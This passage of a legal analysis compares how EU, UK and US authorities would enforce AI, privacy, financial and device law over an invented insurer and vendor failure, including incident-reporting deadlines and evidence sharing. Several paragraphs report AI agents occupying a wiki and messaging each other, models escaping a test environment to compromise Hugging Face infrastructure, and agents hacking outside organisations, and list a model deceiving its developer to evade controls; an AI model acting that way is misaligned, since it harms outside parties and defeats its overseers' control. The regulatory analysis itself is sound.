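The AI Office received its new powers well before most of the rules it will enforce with them take effect. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI in products. Until then, the AI Office and national authorities can enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules against high-risk systems, but they can't penalise a company for the poor testing or missing records that the high-risk rules will prohibit.

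The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's 2025 official answers on medical devices treated each individual device as a separate product, so a unit sold after the deadline would have had to comply. The preamble to the omnibus instead applies the deadline to each type and model. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties as long as the design stays the same.

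This exemption will probably cause many disputes about AI updates. A developer has a reason to get a first version onto the market early and then describe every later change as minor. Companies update software constantly, so the exemption should cover fewer systems over time, but a regulator may discover only after a failure that a company considered itself exempt.

### Data protection authorities

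The AI Act does not reduce what a data protection authority can do, because it leaves the GDPR intact apart from two permissions to use personal data. If the AI Office opened a case against a chatbot, Ireland's Data Protection Commission could still investigate the same behaviour, provided it involved personal data.

The permission relevant to the insurer example, in the new Article 4a, lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data, such as health records, to find and correct bias. The provider must show that artificial or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the records, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The vendor could have used this permission to check whether its system overcharged people with some illnesses. If it had not, the authority enforcing the AI Act might well ask why, and if it had, the data protection authority might ask whether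 it met the conditions. Developers will probably worry about criticism either way, though both authorities would be working from the same list of conditions.

The AI Act also requires an insurer to assess a pricing system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the GDPR requires an assessment of the privacy risks. The omnibus lets the insurer reuse the relevant parts of the privacy assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, but each authority can still reach its own conclusion about the reused material.

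The omnibus asks authorities to avoid overlaps and "divergent enforcement", but only in its preamble and with no procedure for settling a disagreement. The data protection rules may also change before 2029. White & Case noted in its July alert that a wider package, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR.

### Financial supervisors

An insurance supervisor checks whether an insurer can pay its claims, whether its managers control its risks, and whether it treats customers fairly, although some countries give that last task to a separate authority. If an insurer used AI to set prices, the supervisor would want to know who approved the system, what data it uses, how staff test it, and who would notice if prices went wrong. Under Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, an insurer remains responsible for work it outsources, and the supervisor must have access to the outside company's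 data and premises. The supervisor can order the insurer to repair its controls, make it hold more capital in some cases and, if the failings are serious enough, withdraw its licence. It generally can't make insurers submit their prices for approval in advance, so it may learn about overcharging only from complaints.

The AI Act raises many of the same questions. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, compared the Act with existing rules for banks and payment firms, focusing on credit scoring. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* summarises the results. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep logs and report incidents. Banks already have to manage and monitor their risks, keep records, and report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA),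 an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, including insurers.

The EBA regards these duties as complementary. The AI Act goes further on monitoring by treating a bank or insurer that follows its sector's internal governance rules as having met the Act's monitoring duty. A technology vendor that is not a financial firm cannot meet the duty this way.

The shortcut seems reasonable for record-keeping, but monitoring is harder to treat as one task. Bank supervisors have traditionally cared whether a credit model predicts who will repay, since bad predictions lose money. But a model that predicts repayment accurately can still treat a group of people unlawfully. If supervisors accept the usual risk reports as proof of monitoring, they could miss the harm that the AI Act's rules on credit scoring and insurance pricing were mainly meant to address.

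### Medical device authorities

Before a medical device goes on sale, an independent testing organisation called a notified body examines the maker's clinical evidence, software tests and quality controls, unless the device is in the lowest risk class. After the device goes on sale, the national device authority handles reports of harm. It can inspect the maker, test samples, demand corrections, and restrict or recall the device. For a symptom checker, the authority would want to know whether the advice was accurate for the patients who use it, and how soon the maker noticed a problem.

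The AI Act adds to these checks because device law does not explicitly cover the risks specific to AI. The European Commission's 2025 answers explain how the two laws apply together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, and the EU's AI Board both endorsed the answers, though the answers are not legally binding.

| Subject | Required by device law | Added by the AI Act |
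|---|---|---|
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended patients | Training and testing data that the maker has examined for bias |
| Risks | Control of risks to health and safety | Control of risks to fundamental rights |
| Records | Technical documents, and tracing of each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the system behaves |
| Human control | Design that reduces mistakes by users | Ways for a person to oversee the system and step in |
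| After sale | Collecting data on performance and reporting harm | Watching for effects from other AI systems, where relevant; monitoring by the deployer too |

A maker can put the evidence for both laws into one technical file and run one quality system, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements in the same assessment. This leaves less duplication than one would expect from counting the two laws' articles. Most of the extra work is in the right-hand column. By August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on how to combine the two sets of duties.

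A vendor's update might need fresh approval under the AI Act but not under device law, or the reverse. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a term it defines independently of device law's test for important changes. A maker does not need a new assessment if it planned the update in advance and had the notified body check the plan. For an unplanned update, it has to apply both tests.

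The AI Act leaves a gap for AI devices that hospitals build for their own use. Hospitals that meet certain conditions do not need a notified body for these devices, so the devices do not count as high-risk, even though they can do patients the same harm as a manufacturer's devices. The 2025 answers acknowledge the risk and promise further guidance.

The revision of device law may change this division of labour again. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the proposed text would require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed device rules. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December, earlier than the early 2027 target the Council of the EU had reported in mid-2026. If the proposal becomes law, the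 device authority will probably still investigate a faulty symptom checker, but the set of rules it can enforce would change.

### The United Kingdom

The UK spreads oversight of AI across its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper proposed five general principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked each regulator to apply them within its own field. The principles did not give any regulator new powers.

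In the insurer example, the Financial Conduct Authority would handle the overcharging. Since 2023 its Consumer Duty has required financial firms to aim for good outcomes for customers, including fair value. A second financial regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, would mainly consider whether the failure threatened the insurer's finances. The medicines and devices regulator would examine the symptom checker, the ICO would investigate the exposed records, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could look into discrimination.

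This arrangement has no equivalent of the EU's second layer, so a British insurer would not have to satisfy both an insurance rule and an AI rule about the same logs. The weakness is that a regulator can act only if an existing law covers the harm. Ofcom described one such gap, for chatbots, in the Grok case, and the pricing vendor may expose another. The vendor is not a financial firm, so the Financial Conduct Authority would have to work mostly through the insurer, and the ICO could pursue the vendor only over its handling of personal data. If the vendor simply tested its update badly, it is unclear whether any regulator could penalise it.

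### The United States

In the United States, power is also divided between the federal government and the states. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA, the main health privacy law, which covers health insurers and the vendors that handle patient records for them. State attorneys general can enforce both HIPAA and their own states' consumer laws. If the system scored loan applicants instead, federal bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would be involved.

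The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states and limits the FTC's role where state law already regulates the business. The rule on overcharging would be simpler than in Europe. Since 2014, federal law has barred health insurers from charging people more for individual or small-employer cover because they are ill. State insurance commissioners usually enforce this and would not need an AI law to do so.

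It is less clear which authority has power over the unsafe advice. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that matches a checklist of common symptoms to possible conditions. A more sophisticated checker could fall outside that policy. Several authorities might therefore act on a company's prices and data security, even though none may have examined its medical advice before patients received it.

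Several authorities looked into chatbots that people use as therapists in 2025. In August, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including the owners of both services, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children, as part of a study rather than a case against them. In November, the FDA's advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. A teenager who relies on one of these chatbots instead of a therapist is a matter for all three authorities. Whether the chatbot's advice is any good is most naturally a question for the FDA, which had not yet gone beyond that meeting.

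State AI laws give power to more authorities. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans certain harmful uses of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it.

Companies that dislike the differences between state AI laws have asked for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides the state ones. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would override many of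 them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, so companies have to obey these laws until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

Pre-emption might also shield an insurer from state rules less than it would shield a chatbot developer. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law does not normally displace state insurance rules unless it specifically relates to insurance. A general AI law that did not mention insurance could therefore leave the insurance commissioners' rules on pricing algorithms in place.

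### Dividing up the insurer example

For the EU, the table shows which authority has power over each part of the invented failure. This assumes that the member state has kept the default arrangements, that the high-risk rules apply to the system, and that another company made any general-purpose model the system is built on.

| Fact | Who enforces the AI Act | Who else can act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
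| The vendor sold a pricing system that overcharges people with one illness | Probably the insurance supervisor | Data protection authority | Double cover, with some doubt about who can reach the vendor |
| The insurer used it to set prices | Insurance supervisor | Data protection authority, consumer authority, equality body; the insurance supervisor again under insurance law | Heavy double cover |
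| The symptom checker gave unsafe advice | Device authority | The same authority under device law | Two laws but one authority |
| Health records leaked | Insurance supervisor or device authority, if the AI system caused the leak | Data protection authority; the insurance supervisor again under DORA | Double cover |
| A single update caused all of this | Each authority for its own part | Each authority for its own part | Repeated questions, and nobody responsible for the whole |

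Authorities are most likely to disagree about the overcharging. An insurance supervisor may accept higher prices for people with a costly illness, if national law allows them and the figures are accurate, because an insurer that ignores costs can go bankrupt. A data protection authority would first ask whether the insurer was allowed to use the health data this way. The insurer might correct its prices to satisfy the supervisor and then learn that it has to stop using the data.

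Authority over the vendor is the least clear. Article 74(6) covers high-risk AI that an insurer uses, which suggests that the insurance supervisor also enforces the AI Act against the company that made the system. But the article was written for regulated financial firms, and a software company could argue that an insurance supervisor has no authority to inspect it. The supervisor could also use the rules on outsourcing, but only if buying the system counts as outsourcing.

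If the vendor had also made the underlying model, who supervised the pricing system might depend on how it was sold. The AI Office would supervise it as a separate product, at least with respect to the vendor. If the vendor sold it with the symptom checker as one system, it might count as "related to" a medical device and stay with the national authorities. The omnibus does not specify how to treat such a bundle, and a vendor could design its product to come under the regulator it preferred.

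The exemption for older systems could remove the AI Act's high-risk rules from the table. If the vendor first sold the pricing system before December 2027 and the symptom checker before August 2028, those rules would apply only if this update or an earlier one had significantly changed the design. The insurance supervisor and the device authority might each have to decide that for their half of the product, and could reach different answers about the same update. The privacy, insurance and device rules would apply either way, but if the exemption applied, nobody could use the AI Act to penalise the vendor for how it tested the update.

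The most practical problem is stopping the harm. On the first day, the insurance supervisor could tell the insurer to go back to its old prices, but it would have no obvious power under insurance law to judge the medical advice. The symptom checker could keep running the same faulty update until the device authority stepped in.

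## Reporting one incident to several authorities

The device authority can step in only once it knows about the failure, and it will usually learn of it from a report that a company is legally required to make. No single report covers everything that went wrong in the insurer example. Each law has its own trigger, deadline and recipient, and some require the insurer to report while others require the vendor to.

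| Law | What starts the duty | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Provider to market surveillance authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
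| GDPR | A security breach exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller to data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
| DORA | A major computer incident | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update 72 hours later; a final report a month after the update |
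| Medical device law | A device causes, or might have caused, death or serious harm to health | Manufacturer to device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
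| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Developer to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

### What starts each clock

The GDPR's 72-hour reporting period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The controller can send the details in stages, but it must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. A processor only has to tell the controller, without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too.

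DORA gives the insurer less time to report but sets a higher threshold for reporting. An incident generally counts as major if it hits a critical service and passes two of several tests, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's customers, lasting over a day or costing over €100,000. A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses can count as major without passing those tests.

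Device law and the AI Act set almost identical reporting deadlines, but device law also covers near misses, while the AI Act requires a report only after actual harm. If a symptom checker tells someone having a heart attack to rest, and a relative calls an ambulance in time, the manufacturer may still have to report the incident under device law.

Under the AI Act, a provider must report an incident immediately once it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm (European Commission, *Article 73*). The outer limit is 15 days, which run from the day the provider learns of the incident or, in some cases, from the day the deployer does. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires providers supervised by the AI Office to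 report to the Office instead. The Office then passes the information to the national authority where the provider or its representative is based.

The omnibus postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but its duty to report on high-risk systems has little to apply to until the definition takes effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore dates the duty to the start of the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. The exemption for older systems also removes this duty, so a vendor whose product is exempt would not have to report under Article 73.

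The two American laws cover a much smaller group of companies. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its critical safety incidents are:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
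- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk

An insurer's pricing error would almost certainly not qualify, even if the vendor had built the system on a frontier model.

### The Commission's guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September that year, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

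The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines causation fairly broadly. A system causes harm, directly or indirectly, if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relying on the result chooses the wrong treatment, the software's provider has to report the patient's injury. A hospital stay can be enough for the injury to count as serious.

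The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights. A breach is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale". The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

The overcharging does not fit the draft's test for serious harm to property, which is about damaged things that people can no longer use. That leaves the fundamental rights category. If 20,000 customers with diabetes paid too much, the vendor would probably have to report it. If the illness were rare and the system overcharged 40 people, the vendor could argue that the scale was too small, although each of them might have lost just as much.

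Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* also argues that the draft assumes one system, one event and a simple line from cause to harm, and so misses harm that builds up through many events or through several systems interacting. Overcharging by a single AI system is an example of the first kind of harm, because each wrong price may look trivial.

### The reduced duty and what it leaves out

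Two paragraphs of Article 73 of the AI Act are meant to prevent duplicate reports. Paragraph 9 covers providers of AI for sensitive uses if another EU law already gives them equivalent reporting duties. A&O Shearman applies it to financial firms under DORA. Paragraph 10 covers medical devices. In both cases, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights law under the AI Act and reports everything else under the other law.

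This works fairly well for devices. Device law requires reports of the same injuries within about the same time, and the device authority usually enforces the AI Act for these products. But a member state may choose a different authority to receive reports of rights violations, so a symptom checker that gives worse advice to women could still lead to separate reports to two authorities.

The omnibus also appears to contain an oversight. For systems that the AI Office supervises, it applies paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 but not paragraph 10. The provider of a search engine with a built-in symptom checker might therefore have to report the same injury to both the AI Office and the device authority.

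Paragraph 9 is harder to defend, because DORA's reporting duty is triggered by a failure of computer security, while the AI Act's is triggered by harm. Suppose an insurer builds its own pricing system, which wrongly quotes a sick customer an unaffordable price. The customer goes without cover, puts off treatment and becomes seriously ill. A technology company that had built the same system would have to report this as harm to health. Paragraph 9 would exempt the insurer from doing so, and DORA would probably not require a report either, since nothing had compromised the insurer's computers. The exemption depends on which laws the provider is subject to, not on whether those laws cover the incident, which weakens the argument that DORA's duty isn't "equivalent" for an incident it does not cover.

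The vendor in the insurer example can't use paragraph 9 because it is not a financial firm. It would have the full AI Act reporting duty for the pricing system and the reduced duty for the symptom checker, even though the same update broke both.

### Borrowed reporting channels

Reporting duties written for other kinds of failure, such as data breaches or outages, sometimes bring an AI failure to an authority's attention. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, these duties are the main mandatory reporting channels until December 2027.

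These reporting arrangements can miss serious harm that an AI system does while the data stay secure and the service stays online. In December 2025, Grok produced sexualised images that the Canadian privacy commissioner found broke privacy law. They probably did not count as a data breach under the GDPR, because nobody had got past X's security, and in that case the 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied. Regulators could still learn about the images from the news because they were public. An insurer's pricing error would not get that publicity, and its customers may not know what other people pay.

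AI-specific duties do not fully solve this. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (broadly, one of the most capable models) must report any serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a 2026 case that tested this duty. For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied an inactive German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and left messages for each other. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September and filed a report, but the Commission would not say when it had received the report.

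OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for such models, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW points out that nobody had stolen anything or shown any measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in this case outside researchers found the posts.

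Another gap is that the reporting duties may not cover models still in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. TNW notes that the Article 55 duties begin only when a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission has pursued the matter. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, listed further questions to both companies in November.

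Other laws have broader reporting triggers. California's deception category does not require anyone to be hurt. British financial firms must tell the Financial Conduct Authority about anything it would reasonably expect to know, which surely includes overcharging thousands of sick customers. An open-ended duty like this suits a supervisor that already knows the firm, but would be hard to apply to every AI vendor. The near-miss rule in device law is probably the better model for the AI Act, because manufacturers and authorities already use it.

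### The timeline for the insurer example

The timeline below is for a case in which the high-risk rules apply, all the customers live in one member state, and the insurer discovers the leak before the wrong prices. That order seems likely because leaks are easier to notice.

| Time | What happens | Reports due |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | The insurer finds that customers can open other people's health records, and tells the vendor | The GDPR and DORA clocks start |
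| Day 0, 15:00 | The insurer classifies the leak as a major incident | First DORA notice by 19:00 |
| Day 3 | Neither company knows the cause | GDPR notice by 09:00; DORA update by 19:00 if the first notice went in at 19:00 |
| Day 4 | The vendor learns that a customer went to hospital after the symptom checker told her to rest at home | The device clock starts |
| Day 6 | The vendor traces the leak to its update | AI Act report on the leak immediately, if the leak is a serious incident, and by day 15 at the latest |
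| Day 9 | The insurer finds the overcharging and tells the vendor | The AI Act clock for overcharging starts |
| Day 14 | | Device report, if the decline in her health was serious and unexpected |
| Day 24 | | AI Act report on the overcharging |
| About day 33 | | Final DORA report |

The insurer has to send three reports before anyone knows that the update was to blame. It may well describe the leak to the data protection authority as a faulty access setting, because that is what its staff can see on day 3. Nobody has yet connected the leak to the medical advice or the prices. The device authority gets its first report up to two weeks after the insurance supervisor does, and neither report has to mention the problem described in the other.

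Some of these dates are uncertain. If the vendor sold the same update in three or more member states, the overcharging might count as a widespread infringement, and the report would be due on day 11 instead of day 24. If the insurer's complaints team had noticed the wrong prices on day 5 but told the vendor only on day 9, an authority might argue that the 15 days began on day 5. The vendor would lose four days because of the insurer's delay, so its contract should require the insurer to pass on such complaints at once.

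The reports could contradict each other in several ways, most obviously about the cause. The insurer blames an access setting on day 3, and the vendor blames its own update on day 6. That is an honest correction as long as the insurer updates its notices. A disagreement over the prices would be more serious. The insurer would probably call them a malfunction, while the vendor might say the system worked as designed and the insurer chose the wrong settings. The vendor could also give that as its reason for not reporting, because the draft guidance limits reporting to harm from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

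The companies could also contradict themselves. If the insurer tells its supervisor that an alarm went off on Friday, but tells the data protection authority that it became aware on Monday, one of its reports may turn out to have been late. The number of people affected may also differ without either figure being wrong, since the GDPR figure covers people whose data leaked and the DORA figure covers customers of the affected service. Companies could avoid many of these discrepancies by keeping one dated record of what they knew and using it for every report.

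On day 6 the vendor will want to withdraw the update. Article 73 requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might hide the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. Withdrawing an update is a repair rather than an investigation, but it could destroy the same evidence. The vendor should not leave unsafe medical advice online to preserve that evidence, so it should save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, notify the authorities and withdraw the update, all on the same day.

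### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting incidents as part of its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI omnibus. A company would fill in one form on a platform operated by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the platform would send the relevant parts to each authority. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many".

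Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws involved: the GDPR, DORA, the general cybersecurity law NIS2, and laws on critical infrastructure, electronic identity and the security of digital products. The omnibus would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for higher-risk breaches. In the example, the leak of health records would still have to be reported, but the deadline would be a day later.

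AI Act incidents are not on the list. Luxembourg's regulator ILR, which is also a market surveillance authority for AI, asked for them to be added, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It also asked what would happen if a report went to the wrong authority, a practical question when several authorities supervise the same product. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) also calls for adding AI Act incidents, along with a single template and aligned deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE is an industry association with an interest in less paperwork, but its complaint that differing deadlines force companies to file premature updates fits the timeline above.

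Six governments oppose the platform itself. The France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), from March, argues that:

- national cybersecurity teams help victims as well as receive reports, and companies have learned to trust them
- most companies operate in one or a few countries, so an EU platform would add a layer without helping them
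- a single store of every country's weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers
- a failure of the platform could interrupt reporting everywhere

The security objection is the strongest. The objection about companies that operate in one country applies less to AI vendors, which often sell the same system across the EU. Some of the concern about trust may also rest on a misunderstanding of the plan, or on doubts that it would work as promised. Tar and Bertuzzi reported in February 2026 that the Commission and ENISA intended to preserve companies' direct ties with national regulators (*EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*).

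The six governments would instead have ENISA run a website that explains what to report and links to the right national authority. They also want common deadlines, templates and definitions, which would probably help companies more than either website. But their proposed legal text provides for "no changes to the respective legislation", so on its own it would only create the website.

By June, Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, had proposed a compromise with support from more than a dozen member states, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. ENISA would run an information point, and countries could set up their own entry points if these were compatible with one another. Estonia suggested that countries develop common open-source software. Cyprus hoped to settle the Council's negotiating position by the end of June. The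 latest confirmed status is from July, when White & Case described the wider package as still under negotiation.

Even under the original plan, the single entry point would start at least 18 months after approval, with a possible six-month extension, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*. If approval came at the end of 2026, it would launch between mid-2028 and the end of that year, just in time to be used in the insurer example.

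The proposed platform would not help much in this case. The insurer could combine its DORA and GDPR notices into one form, but the vendor would still send its device report and its AI Act reports separately, since the proposal covers neither. Adding the AI Act to the platform would reduce the number of forms, but two companies with different knowledge and interests would still be reporting.

Authorities would still investigate separately even if the insurer filed a single form. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, for NIS2, the triggers, required content and deadlines would stay the same, and the portal would forward each notice to the authorities that already receive it. The insurance supervisor and the data protection authority would therefore each open a file on the leak and could each send the insurer questions. The AI Act adds another deadline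 by requiring a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. That authority might order the vendor to change the system while the data protection authority was still asking how the old version worked.

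## Sharing evidence and investigating together

Authorities could avoid many repeated questions and some conflicting orders by sharing the evidence they collect, but they usually need a legal basis to do so. For example, when an insurer hands over documents during an inspection, the insurance supervisor receives them for the purposes of insurance law and must keep them confidential. If a data protection authority wants the same documents for a different purpose, the supervisor can share them only if a rule permits the transfer.

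### How evidence moves between authorities

Rules on sharing information can be strict. Under British financial law, staff of the Financial Conduct Authority commit an offence if they pass on a firm's confidential information without consent, unless regulations permit disclosure to that recipient for that purpose. Lawyers call such permissions gateways. Canada's federal privacy law is more relaxed, at least between privacy offices, and lets the federal commissioner make agreements with provincial commissioners to coordinate their work and share information.

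A gateway may also limit what the recipient can do with the evidence. Competition authorities in the EU can send each other confidential documents, but can use them as evidence only in competition cases, and only on the subject for which the sender collected them. If a similar limit applied in the insurer example, the data protection authority could use the vendor's test records in its inquiry into the leak but might have to request them again for a case about overcharging. The limit stops an authority with broad inspection powers from collecting documents for one that lacks them, though the second request seems wasteful.

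Confidentiality probably matters most to the vendor, whose pricing model is a trade secret. Every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak, and some authorities have to answer freedom of information requests. The company can solve part of the problem by consenting to the transfer or by sending the same documents to every authority.

Protection against self-incrimination is harder to work around. A company may have to answer a supervisor's questions, and the answers may later reach an authority that can punish it. Since the *Orkem* ruling of 1989, the European Commission has been able to demand facts and documents from companies in competition cases, but not answers that amount to admitting a breach. Individuals have more protection. In 2021 the EU Court ruled that a person may refuse to answer a financial regulator if the answers could expose them to a penalty of a criminal nature. In the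 United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination does not cover companies.

Sharing evidence can reduce how much of it regulators are able to collect. An engineer at the vendor might speak freely to a device inspector who only wants to know why the symptom checker failed, but say much less if a prosecutor could read the inspector's notes.

EU law has few general rules on sharing between authorities in different fields. In *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, de Hert and Hajduk (2024) describe the GDPR as "agnostic" on the subject and find only scattered provisions in later digital laws. They consider the AI Act more detailed than the Digital Services Act. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to exchange information with the bodies that protect fundamental rights, cooperate fully with them when an AI system puts those rights at risk,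 and tell them about serious incidents that breach those rights. De Hert and Hajduk count data protection authorities among these bodies.

These duties would help the data protection authority in the insurer example if the insurance supervisor was acting under the AI Act. It is less clear that they would cover papers the supervisor had collected under insurance law. In July the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information, presumably because it thought the existing rules were not enough.

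### When one authority may apply another's law

Sometimes an authority needs an answer to a legal question from another field, as well as documents. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, needed one in its case against Meta. Facebook's terms let Meta combine what people did on Facebook with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The Bundeskartellamt considered this an abuse of Meta's dominant position, partly because, in its view, the terms broke the GDPR, a law it does not enforce.

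In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the EU Court ruled that a competition authority may find a company's terms inconsistent with the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse, but that it must cooperate with the data protection authorities. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's record of the case, sets out how the cooperation required depends on what those authorities have done.

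| Position of the data protection authority | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| It has already decided on these terms or similar ones | Follow the decision, and consult if its scope is unclear |
| It is investigating them | Consult, and possibly wait for the decision |
| It has not acted, but the competition authority thinks the terms break the GDPR | Consult before going further |
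| It raises no objection, or does not reply within a reasonable time | The competition authority may continue |

A competition authority that follows the decision "remains free to draw its own conclusions" under competition law, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find*. A practice that is lawful under the GDPR can still be an abuse by a dominant company.

The ruling is about competition authorities, but it rests on the EU treaties' duty of sincere cooperation, which binds national authorities generally. De Hert and Hajduk read the case as opening the way for other authorities to deal with data protection questions as part of their own cases. If an insurance supervisor wanted to call the insurer's prices unfair because they were based on unlawfully used health data, it would probably have to consult the data protection authority first. That could spare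 the insurer from changing its prices twice.

The ruling does not specify how long a reasonable time is, which matters if customers are being overcharged in the meantime. It also requires the authorities to consult each other but leaves open which confidential documents they may share.

In January 2025 the EDPB recommended that privacy and competition authorities set up dedicated teams as single contact points, teach each other their basic concepts, agree on formal protocols and run joint inquiries, according to Inside Global Tech's *EDPB highlights the importance of cooperation between data protection and competition authorities* (2025). In July 2026 the EDPB was still preparing guidelines on how the two fields fit together and scheduled a consultation meeting for October, according to its *Stakeholder event on guidelines on the interplay between data protection and competition* (2026).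 AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority, reports in *DMA and GDPR* that the board is also writing guidelines on data protection and the AI Act with the AI Office.

The UK relies more on voluntary cooperation. The ICO, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where they can plan work together and pool expertise. The forum is not a regulator, so it can't open a case, demand documents or fine anyone, and its members still need a legal gateway to share confidential evidence. After the ICO and Ofcom announced their Grok cases together, Macfarlanes predicted more coordinated action of this kind and advised companies to prepare for questions from several regulators at once. In a British version of the insurer example, the forum would connect the authorities responsible for the prices and the leaked records,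 but not the medicines and devices regulator, which is not a member.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when several authorities investigate without a shared evidence file. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

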